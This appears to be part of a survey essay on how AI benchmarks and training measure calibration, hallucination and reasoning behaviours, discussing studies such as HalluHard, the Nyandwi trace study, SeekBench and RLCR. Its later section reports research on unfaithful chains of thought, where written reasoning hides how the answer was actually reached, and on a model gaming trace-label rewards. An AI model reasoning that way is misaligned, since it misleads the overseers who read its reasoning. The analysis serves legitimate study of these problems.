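Artificial Analysis scores AA-Omniscience from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise the score, errors lower it and refusals leave it unchanged, so 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones. When the test launched in November 2025, the top frontier models on it scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By late 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The test moved to version 1.1 between those dates, so the size of the gain is only approximate.

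Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, answering 68% of the questions correctly, but it came third overall. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the description suggests, Fable 5.1 got about 22% wrong, while Carbon, whose accuracy was no higher than 66%, got at most about 12% wrong.

The penalty for wrong answers also determines how much caution helps a model's score. Suppose Carbon did get 66% right and 12% wrong. At a penalty of 1, it would lead Fable 5.1 by 54 to 46. With the same answers, it would lead by 30 to 2 at a penalty of 3, and both models would score far below zero at a penalty of 9. A model that knew the penalty would presumably answer less often, so these numbers don't predict the results of an open-rubric test, but they show how much a ranking depends on the penalty the benchmark's designers choose.

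The combined score is also easy to misread. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Carbon as the least likely to hallucinate. Artificial Analysis lists a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, as having the lowest hallucination rate. Carbon has the best balance of knowledge and errors, which isn't the same thing. (None of these rankings lasts long. Claude Fable 5.2 soon overtook Carbon on the wider Intelligence Index, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported.)

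Developers' own figures need even more caution. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised its hallucination rates on the day it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2%, and the rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available models' performance. That may be entirely reasonable, but a rate that changes this much in a day can't support fine comparisons between companies. The 2% rate also isn't comparable with a wrong-answer rate on AA-Omniscience, which uses different questions from OpenAI's test.

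Those tests only record whether the model answered. In Humanity's Last Exam, models give their confidence as a percentage, which Scale AI uses to calculate a root-mean-square calibration error. This resembles ECE, except that the gap in each bin is squared before averaging and the square root is taken afterward, so large gaps count for more. The table gives Scale AI's results for February 18, 2026, as reproduced in *Humanity's Last Exam* on Kris Yotam's wiki. These models are older than the ones above.

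| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 89% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% | 84% |

The last column is the highest average confidence consistent with the other two numbers. A model reaches it if it is overconfident by the same amount in every bin. The true averages could be lower, but if they are close to this limit, the models were about 80% to 96% confident on average, whether they got 4% of the questions right or 46%. Most of the drop in calibration error from the weakest models to the strongest would then come from answering more questions correctly, with little or no improvement in judging which answers to doubt.

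Errors in the answer key may account for part of the 80-point gap, but they can hardly explain all of it. The research organization FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. When the key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer is marked incorrect and so looks overconfident.

### A source that exists and a source that supports the claim

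A model that abstains when it should can still misreport where its information came from. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests this using 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test is instructed to cite sources for its factual claims.

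Outside coding, a judge built on GPT-5-mini extracts individual claims, looks up the cited sources and reads them in full, including PDFs. It then checks whether each source exists as described and whether its content supports the claim. One example that failed cites the SimpleQA paper correctly but says that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

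A claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. The rate therefore measures grounding, so a rate of 84% doesn't mean 84% of the claims are false.

The figures below are for the research questions, for which Fan and colleagues report the two failures separately. The last column is all failed claims minus those with missing sources, which leaves claims whose source is real but doesn't support them.

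| Model | Source missing or misdescribed | Content not supported | Either failure | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.2% |

Web search removed most of the invented sources for both models. It also halved the share of Opus 4.5's claims whose cited source was real but didn't support them. That share hardly changed for GPT-5.2, which found real papers to cite but kept attributing claims to them that they didn't contain.

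Part of the reason is that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they retrieved, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, whereas Claude relied more on encyclopedic sources, and Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the difference between them. Claude's lower rate may then reflect a preference for sources it could read. That preference is sensible, but a reward for supported claims might also teach a model to avoid specialist literature.

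On about 120 claims from ten responses, the judge agreed with the human annotators' consensus 97.0% of the time about whether the source was right and 87.9% of the time about whether the content supported the claim. The two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time about support. A fall from 83.9% to 29.5% is therefore reliable, but a difference of two or three points between models probably isn't. Search didn't help everywhere. GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse with it on legal cases (35.6% against 33.5%), and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on coding.

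*HalluHard* also found that failure rates outside coding tended to rise in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later, and Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes because their input for each response includes the whole conversation. In coding, failure rates tended to fall, which they attribute to users narrowing the task from "build this" to "fix this function".

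More reasoning didn't reliably help with any of this, and a longer answer contains more claims that can be wrong. On legal cases, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Opus 4.5's failure rate stayed near 45% at every level, while the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073.

In a separate test of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about obscure facts and invented things, such as nonexistent paintings and papers. Models were more likely to decline to answer questions about the invented things, perhaps because obscure facts appear in the training text just often enough to prompt a guess. GPT-5.2-thinking abstained more on this test than GPT-5.2 without reasoning, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite pattern. AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of unanswerable questions by Kirichenko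 and colleagues, had found that adding reasoning made models abstain less, but that evidently isn't true of every model.

### Getting easy questions right every time

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released on November 24, 2026, tests reliability differently, with 544 elementary text and image prompts covering 20 basic capabilities. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says the aim is to measure whether a model can solve such tasks, and slight variations of them, every time.

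Requiring every attempt to be correct is a demanding standard, because a model with a 99% chance of being right on each of ten independent attempts has only about a 90% chance of getting all ten right. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the top twelve models scored between 99.3% and 100% when one correct attempt was enough. When every attempt had to be correct, the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

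Google's announcement doesn't mention stated confidence, credit for abstaining or any check of sources. A model that correctly told the user it would misread the sign one time in ten would apparently score no higher than an equally accurate model that claimed certainty. The exam measures something users care about, since people usually ask an easy question once and don't expect to check the answer. But a model can raise its score by making fewer mistakes without getting better at recognizing the ones it still makes.

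### One model, many scores

These benchmarks can't establish that models guess because developers rewarded correct answers in training, since too many other factors affect the scores. With no change in training, one sentence in the prompt cut GPT-5-mini's abstentions from 63% to 1.5%, and web search halved the overall failure rate of Opus 4.5 on *HalluHard*.

Some of the errors probably also arise before any reward is applied. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn, a model trained only to predict text will tend to produce falsehoods at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training might reduce such errors, leave them alone or make the model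 state them more confidently, and a test of the finished model measures only the result.

The comparison of GPT-5-mini with o4-mini has the same limitation. The models belong to different generations, and the one that abstains more may do so because of its data, its rewards, its instructions about when to answer, or OpenAI's choice of which version to release. Kalai and colleagues offer a plausible account in which accuracy scores influence all of these decisions, but their audit shows only that the incentive exists. Measuring its effect would require training copies of the same model that differ only in the reward.

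## Trace studies: which reasoning behaviors go with correct answers

In trace studies, unlike benchmarks, researchers read the reasoning a model wrote before its answer, label the behaviors they find, and check which ones accompany correct answers. A behavior that accompanies correct answers but that current training doesn't encourage is an obvious candidate for a reward. Nyandwi and colleagues identified their four qualities this way.

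### Nine behaviors in 15,282 traces

Nyandwi and colleagues collected traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Eight handle only text and seven also accept images. Most belong to same-family pairs of a "thinking" model (a reasoning model) and an "instruct" model, whose post-training did not aim at long reasoning. The researchers tested the text-only models on LogiQA2 (logic questions), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge in 14 fields). The other seven were tested on VisualPuzzles, MathVista and MMMU, which cover a similar range with images.

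GPT-4o judged every trace. It received the question, the correct answer and the model's full output, and marked nine behaviors and seven failure modes as present or absent. For each behavior b, Nyandwi and colleagues then computed

Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent).

GPT-4o marked confidence calibration as present in 4,362 text traces, and 99.6% of those had the right answer. Of the 3,920 text traces where it did not, 20.0% had the right answer. The difference, called the Behavioral Lift, is 79.6 percentage points.

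| Behavior | Thinking models, MATH-500 | Instruct models, MATH-500 | Lift, text models | Lift, image models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 54.6% | 12.5% | +12.4 | +20.1 |
| Hypothesis testing | 42.8% | 12.8% | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | 43.5% | 8.1% | −13.9 | −16.1 |
| Confidence calibration | 66.1% | 67.9% | +79.6 | +72.2 |
| Knowledge alignment | 78.9% | 74.4% | +80.3 | +53.7 |
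| Self-awareness | 52.6% | 36.8% | +52.7 | +62.0 |
| Goal tracking | 80.4% | 81.7% | +52.5 | +30.6 |
| Evidence citation | 86.1% | 91.2% | +49.1 | +34.9 |
| Planning | 91.2% | 92.3% | +26.3 | +6.6 |

(Hypothesis testing means considering alternatives, and self-awareness means recognizing that some information is missing.)

Thinking models correct themselves, try alternatives and express doubt far more often than instruct models do, but these three behaviors have some of the lowest Lifts. Confidence calibration, knowledge alignment and self-awareness have the highest Lifts, and thinking models show little or no consistent advantage in the first two. Nyandwi and colleagues call this mismatch the Amplification-Lift Gap and use it as their main argument for changing what training rewards.

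They also warn that Lift is descriptive and doesn't show that a behavior causes correct answers. A model may sound appropriately confident and answer correctly because it is already on the right track, in which case teaching it to sound that way would not improve its answers.

### Length, training stage and size

Thinking models produce longer traces, which leaves more room for every behavior. Nyandwi and colleagues so sorted the traces into five groups by word count and compared the two kinds of model within each group. In text models, the three amplified behaviors were still more common in thinking traces in every group except the shortest.

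The study also tested two early versions of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Both had been trained to imitate example answers but had not yet gone through RLVR. Calibration and knowledge alignment again had the highest Lifts. The thinking version corrected itself in 34.5% of its traces and the instruct version in 1.0%. A 0/1 reward applied to OLMo-3 cannot have caused this difference, though the example traces may have come from other models trained with such a reward. Changing the reward may therefore not be enough to change how often a model corrects itself or voices doubt.

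The pattern also holds in larger models. On MathVista, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL corrected itself in 61.3% of thinking traces and 11.3% of instruct traces. But self-correction's Lift fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion, while calibration's Lift rose from 57.7 to 68.7. The larger thinking model also expressed doubt less often than the smaller one (43.7% compared with 66.7%), which fits the view that expressed doubt mostly reflects how hard a model finds the question.

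### Comparing traces on the same question

Question difficulty can distort Lift, because a model has more reason to correct itself on hard questions, which it often gets wrong anyway. Suppose self-correction raises accuracy from 20% to 40% on hard questions and from 90% to 95% on easy ones. If 80% of the traces with self-correction come from hard questions, their overall accuracy is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 95% = 51%. If 20% of the traces without it come from hard questions, their overall accuracy is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 90% = 76%. Self-correction then has a Lift of −25 points, even though it improves accuracy on both hard and easy questions.

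Nyandwi and colleagues tested for this by having Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times. For each problem, they compared the accuracy of traces with and without a given behavior. The table shows the results for the thinking version of Qwen3-4B next to the Lift across all thinking text models.

| Behavior | Lift, all thinking text models | Same-question difference, Qwen3-4B thinking |
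|---|---|---|
| Knowledge alignment | +79.1 | +59.6 |
| Confidence calibration | +76.2 | +30.5 |
| Self-awareness | +54.0 | +18.7 |
| Self-correction | +16.5 | +26.7 |
| Hypothesis testing | +0.6 | +4.8 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | −14.5 | +0.6 |

Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that the same broad ranking holds. This is true of most of the list, but self-correction moves up a lot. In the first column, it trails calibration by 60 points. In the second, it overtakes self-awareness and trails calibration by only 4 points, with overlapping confidence intervals. The image version of the same model gives a similar result, with 18.6 points for calibration and 15.3 for self-correction.

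The two columns cover different models and questions, so difficulty may not explain the whole change. Still, the claim that training amplifies unhelpful behaviors looks well supported for expressed doubt and hypothesis testing, but much weaker for self-correction in thinking models.

### What the calibration label measures

An accuracy of 99.6% among traces labeled confidence calibration is suspicious. A perfectly calibrated model gets 40 of every 100 answers wrong when it is 60% confident, and those 40 traces should get the label as much as the other 60. The judge is instructed to apply the label both when a model is confident about strong reasoning and when it is uncertain about weak reasoning. The trace from the running example that stopped at 47 with 30% confidence should therefore qualify.

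Of roughly 3,150 text traces with wrong answers, GPT-4o marked about 970 as expressing doubt but only 0.6%, fewer than 20, as calibrated. So in nearly all the traces where a model expressed doubt and then answered wrongly, GPT-4o didn't count the model's confidence as calibrated.

The result was even more extreme in an additional test, in which seven frontier models answered GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o labeled 794 responses as calibrated, and only about one of these was wrong, even though more than 230 wrong responses included expressions of doubt.

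The likely explanation is that the judge had seen the correct answer. A judge who knows that 47 is wrong can easily decide that even 30% confidence in it was too high. The label may therefore partly record whether the answer was correct, and if so, much of its Lift comes from how the label was assigned.

Two checks in the appendices bear on whether the label reflects more than correctness. The first looks at lucky guesses, which are right answers reached by wrong reasoning. GPT-4o gave the label to 3.4% of lucky guesses in text models and 95.9% of soundly reasoned traces. The second check used probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activations. Among correct traces alone, a probe on Qwen3-4B's thinking version predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance.

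So the label is more than a copy of the checker's verdict. But both results also fit a label that means "correct and well reasoned", which would have a very high Lift whatever confidence the model had expressed. GPT-4o's more general quality labels have similar Lifts in text models, with 69.9 points for valid logical steps and 76.8 for understanding the context. The most direct test would be to hide the correct answer from the judge, but Nyandwi and colleagues don't report one. Other LLM judges and a manual review mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but that doesn't rule out influence from the correct answer if they had seen it too.

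The self-correction label applies to any trace that revises an earlier claim, whether or not the revision is an improvement, while the calibration and knowledge alignment labels apply only if the model did something well. The Amplification-Lift Gap may therefore come partly from comparing labels for doing something with labels for doing it well. In the image models, mentioning visual details had a Lift of −3.3 points, but describing them accurately had a Lift of +60.9.

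This distinction suggests that it would be a mistake to reward a model for each citation or expression of doubt, but it doesn't show that better calibration would make more answers correct.

### Recoveries and lucky guesses

Nyandwi and colleagues' second measure is the Recovery Rate:

Recovery = P(correct | at least one failure mode present).

On MATH-500, thinking models reached the right answer in 40.8% of traces with a detected failure, compared with 17.8% for instruct models. On LogiQA2, thinking models did worse, at 11.1% compared with 24.5%. Nyandwi and colleagues infer that thinking helps on tasks that benefit from long computation, but can hurt when quickly recognizing the form of an argument is enough.

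The difficulty is that every lucky guess, like the lucky trace in the running example, counts as a failure and therefore as a recovery. The published failure rates let us estimate how many of the recoveries are lucky guesses.

Traces with no detected failure were right 96% to 99% of the time. Take 98%, and let F be the share of MATH-500 traces from thinking models with a detected failure. Their overall accuracy was 81.4%, so

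0.814 = 0.408F + 0.98(1 − F),

which gives F ≈ 0.29. Recovered traces are then 0.29 × 40.8%, or about 12% of all traces. Lucky guesses are 7.9% of all traces, or about two-thirds of the recoveries. Without them, the Recovery Rate falls from 40.8% to about 14%. The table repeats this estimate for every benchmark, with thinking models first in each pair.

| Benchmark | Recovery Rate | Lucky guesses, share of all traces | Estimated recovery without lucky guesses |
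|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.8% / 17.8% | 7.9% / 3.6% | 14% / 6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16.8% / 6.3% | 6.6% / 2.7% | 5% / 1% |
| LogiQA2 | 11.1% / 24.5% | 4.4% / 11.8% | 2% / 3% |
| VisualPuzzles | 23.0% / 8.4% | 15.1% / 5.1% | 5% / 2% |
| MathVista | 45.9% / 47.5% | 11.9% / 27.0% | 16% / 4% |
| MMMU | 32.9% / 33.8% | 11.5% / 18.3% | 14% / 8% |

On all six benchmarks, the kind of model with the higher Recovery Rate also made more lucky guesses. Removing these guesses greatly lowers every rate and nearly eliminates the instruct models' lead on LogiQA2. As Nyandwi and colleagues observe, instruct models did better there because they took more shortcuts that happened to work. On the other five benchmarks, thinking models still recover more often, so their main claim about thinking models still holds. It now also applies to MathVista and MMMU, where the original rates were about equal.

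The estimate may remove too much. In text models, GPT-4o found self-correction in 46.2% of lucky guesses, compared with 24.0% of sound traces, so some traces counted as lucky guesses may have reached the right answer through a real, if untidy, correction. Among traces with a detected failure, those with self-correction were 39 points more likely to end in a right answer. This association is much stronger than self-correction's overall Lift and supports the idea that correction matters mainly after something has gone wrong. But it is hard to interpret, because some of those right answers were also lucky guesses.

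### Asking for the behaviors directly

In one experiment, Nyandwi and colleagues avoided the problem of a judge who knows the answer by comparing the accuracy of Qwen3-4B's thinking version under two prompts. In the "High-Lift" prompt, they told the model to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning, identify the right framework for the domain, and notice missing information. In the "Low-Lift" prompt, they told it to express doubt at every step.

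| Benchmark | High-Lift prompt | No added prompt | Low-Lift prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.6% | 84.8% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (mathematics) | 62.0% | 58.4% | 46.3% |
| GPQA | 49.8% | 49.1% | 45.6% |

The High-Lift prompt produced significant gains on the two mathematics benchmarks, but neither difference from the baseline on GPQA was statistically significant. Nyandwi and colleagues attribute the weak GPQA result to the model performing near chance. That can't be right, since guessing among GPQA's four options gives about 25%.

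It is also unclear which part of the High-Lift prompt helped. On MATH-500, the prompt raised the share of traces labeled calibrated only from 58.6% to 62.0%, and self-awareness fell. Expressed doubt changed most, dropping from 55.0% of traces to 33.8%. The gain may have come from less hesitation, from the reminder to find the right framework, or from both. Nyandwi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary for this reason and want controlled training studies next.

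### Search agents and their evidence

SeekBench, the benchmark for search agents introduced earlier, labels each step instead of the whole trace. Three experts annotated 190 traces with more than 1,800 steps, and Shao and colleagues used these to build the labeling scheme. GPT-4.1-mini then applied it to 28,493 traces from seven question-answering datasets. The researchers compared a base model (Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct), the same model with a few worked examples in its prompt ("few-shot"), and four agents trained with reinforcement learning.

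At each turn, the retrieved evidence gets one point if it is clear and one if it is sufficient, and a score of 2 counts as good evidence. Three measures build on this:

- Grounding is the share of a trace's reasoning steps whose factual claims all have support in the retrieved evidence, averaged over traces.
- Recovery is the share of traces that have reached good evidence, or a correct answer, by a given turn.
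- Calibration error is the distance from an ideal policy of answering when the evidence is good and only then.

Reinforcement learning seems to have made the agents more careful about when to answer. They gave a final answer without finding good evidence in 35.3% of cases, compared with 63.1% for the base model and 51.1% with few-shot prompting. But part of the improvement was reluctance to answer, as failures to answer despite good evidence rose from 3.0% to 8.5%. The overall calibration error hardly changed (0.309 against 0.329).

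Good evidence also didn't guarantee a correct answer. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% when they answered without supporting evidence, so finding good evidence doesn't by itself justify high confidence.

Few-shot prompting scored highest on grounding, at 0.27, ahead of every trained agent. Shao and colleagues conclude that training on final answers fails to teach grounded reasoning. In one of their examples, an agent was asked who won the first Celebrity Big Brother. Its first search returned a passage naming Jack Dee as the winner, but the agent wrote that it still had to find out who won, searched again, and eventually gave the right answer.

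The grounding score has a flaw that weakens this conclusion. Under its instructions, the judge marks a step as "not grounded" if it contains only a plan and no factual claim. A step such as "next I should search for the director's birthplace" therefore lowers the score even though it makes no claim that needs evidence, which penalizes agents that write many plans. Search-R1, one of the trained agents, scores only 0.08 overall but 0.63 on the steps that combine retrieved information, where grounding matters most. When Shao and colleagues gave it evidence that other agents had collected, its answers beat those agents' own answers by an average of 1.27 points of F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answer. This was the largest gain of any trained agent in the test. Its low overall score therefore appears to be a poor measure of how well it uses evidence.

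The recovery measure has a more basic problem. The printed formula defines the moment of recovery as the first turn t at which

E(t) = 2 or correct = 1,

where E(t) is the evidence score at turn t and "correct" refers to the trace's final answer. The second condition doesn't depend on t. If the final answer is right, it already holds at the first turn, so the formula counts every correct trace as recovered from the start, even if its evidence never improved. Shao and colleagues may have computed something more sensible than they printed, since their text describes the condition as producing a correct answer. But if they used the formula as written, it is no surprise that ASearcher, the most accurate agent, also had the best recovery.

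### Behaviors that help a model learn

Self-correction looks much more valuable in an experiment by Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, 2025). They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out poor at the game and received the same reinforcement learning, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

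Before reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its results, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backward from the target more often than Llama did. To test whether this mattered, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on example traces that contained these behaviors and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen's performance.

Examples with wrong answers worked just as well if they showed the behaviors. Examples with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left Llama at roughly 30% to 35%. The improvement therefore came from the behaviors, not from correct examples or longer traces. Llama backtracked and checked more often as training continued. If the examples had included all four behaviors, the other two faded.

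This is stronger evidence than a Lift, because Gandhi and colleagues changed the behavior and measured the effect. It is also much narrower, with two small models and one number game for most of the tests. (They did get a similar result after giving Llama extra pretraining on ordinary mathematical texts rich in the four behaviors.)

The result from Gandhi and colleagues is compatible with the low Lift of self-correction, because Lift compares finished traces, whereas they measured how much a model improves with training. If a model never backtracks, it can't produce a trace in which backtracking leads to a right answer, so a 0/1 reward can't reinforce backtracking. Backtracking may therefore be worth having at the start of training even if it fails most of the time. This is a reason not to penalize visible correction merely because its Lift is low.

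The experiment also shows how labels can mislead. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing out its checks in words, such as noting that a product was too high, and just tried combinations until it found the right one. A judge looking for explicit verification would have recorded a decline in verification, although the model was still checking its attempts.

### When the written reasoning differs from the computation

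All of these studies depend on the trace being a reasonable guide to how the model reached its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this by trying to predict a model's final answer partway through its trace in three ways: with a probe on the model's activations, with a prompt that makes the model answer immediately, and with a second language model that is given only the text so far.

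On MMLU-Redux, which consists largely of recall questions, the probe could often identify DeepSeek-R1's final answer near the start of the trace, long before the text revealed it. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", for example, the probe predicted the model's choice with over 90% confidence from the first step. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading did not change.

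On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the text-only reader improved together as the trace went on. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference in how fast the two gained accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of that model's text on hard questions may also have been for show. The written reasoning is evidently a better guide when the model has to work out an answer than when it can answer from memory.

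Written doubt matched the probe's readings fairly well in these tests. In DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU-Redux, backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realizations made up 2.0% of steps when the probe was highly confident throughout, compared with 4.5% in the other traces. The abstract describes these moments as occurring "almost exclusively" in traces where the probe's reading shifted a lot. That seems too strong, because the rate in the highly confident traces was still almost half the rate in the others. The timing was also inconsistent. Written reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe's reading for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux but to precede them for GPT-OSS, and the results changed with the length of the window used to match them.

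Other researchers test faithfulness by adding a hint to the prompt. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint is that a Stanford professor favors a particular option, right or wrong, that the model had not chosen before. If the model switches to that option without mentioning the professor, the usual test counts its reasoning as unfaithful. The paper argues that this can be misleading, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

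Results from hint tests also vary. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison, limited to one kind of hint on one benchmark, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. Boppana and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that reinforcement learning makes traces more faithful at first but doesn't make them fully faithful.

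Unfaithful traces limit what a reward based on trace labels can achieve. GPT-4o's calibration label compares written confidence with written reasoning, and a model that settled on its answer early could learn to make the two match without changing how it chose the answer. Scoring a stated percentage against the checker's verdict avoids this problem because the score doesn't depend on whether the trace is faithful.

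## Training experiments: rewarding calibrated confidence

Several research groups have trained models by scoring their stated confidence against the checker's verdict. The researchers can start from the same model, use the same questions and change only the reward to see its effect. Tests of finished models don't allow this comparison.

### RLCR on questions with missing evidence

Damani and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question normally comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts needed for the answer. The researchers gave the model only eight paragraphs per question, keeping both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third and none for the rest, so the model often had to answer without all the evidence. For each question, it wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with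 that answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers trained one copy of the model with RLVR and another with RLCR, whose reward is correctness minus the Brier score.

The table compares them with the starting model and three alternatives. In the first alternative, a second 7-billion-parameter model learns to predict whether the RLVR model's answer is right. In the second, the RLVR model trains further on the Brier score, applied only to its analysis and its confidence. In the third, "I don't know" earns 0.5 during training, though the model is instructed never to abstain in the final test. The HotpotQA test questions include both relevant paragraphs. The unfamiliar questions come from six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

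| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLVR, then Brier score on confidence only | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 52.8% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Credit for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.61 | 54% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
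| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR cut the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell by about one point. The RLVR model's ECE and Brier score both match its error rate in both tests (37% and 46%), which is exactly how a model would score if it stated 100% confidence every time.

Most of RLCR's gain in Brier score on HotpotQA could have come from stating the same lower confidence for every question. If the RLVR model had stated 63% each time, its Brier score would have fallen from 0.37 to 0.23, close to RLCR's 0.21. RLCR did learn more than that, since its AUROC of 0.69 means that its confidence was usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and its stated values covered most of the range from 0 to 1.

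The RLVR model's token probabilities also carried useful information that was missing from its stated confidence. When Damani and colleagues instead measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer, the AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's, but the ECE was still 0.36. This is the inflated model from the theory section, which ranks its answers sensibly but gives them the wrong confidence values. On unfamiliar questions, the AUROC from token probabilities fell to 0.60, well below RLCR's.

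An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still a large error, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge. RLCR's main advantage over the separate classifier on these questions is discrimination. The classifier's AUROC dropped from 0.66 to 0.58, while RLCR's hardly changed. RLCR also doesn't need a second model. Rewarding abstention improved calibration much less, as one would expect from a reward with a single threshold.

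The written analysis accounts for only part of RLCR's improvement in calibration. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its average response shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. A developer who wants to reduce costs could drop the analysis and keep most of the benefit on familiar questions.

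### Does reinforcement learning make models overconfident?

Damani and colleagues say in their abstract that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. Their figures support this only on unfamiliar questions, and not strongly. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the comparison with models trained on Big-Math, a collection of mathematics problems. The table shows both sets of results, with the value before RLVR first in each pair.

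| Run | Accuracy, familiar questions | ECE, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani: Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Damani: Qwen2.5-7B, Big-Math | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Damani: OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 16.4% → 61.7% | 0.79 → 0.38 | 0.48 → 0.48 |
| Damani: Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 61.1% → 62.7% | 0.34 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.29 |
| Lee: Qwen2.5-7B, Big-Math | 41.2% → 56.9% | 0.54 → 0.40 | 0.49 → 0.50 |
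| Lee: Qwen3-8B, Big-Math | 55.6% → 66.6% | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.34 → 0.48 |
| Lee: Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1), Big-Math | 33.2% → 59.5% | 0.63 → 0.35 | 0.44 → 0.53 |

On familiar questions, RLVR lowered the ECE in six of the seven runs, all except the one in which accuracy barely rose. This is consistent with the model's stated confidence staying near certainty while its accuracy improves. On unfamiliar questions, accuracy mostly changed little, and the ECE rose by between 0 and 0.14. The starting models were already very overconfident, so their calibration could not get much worse.

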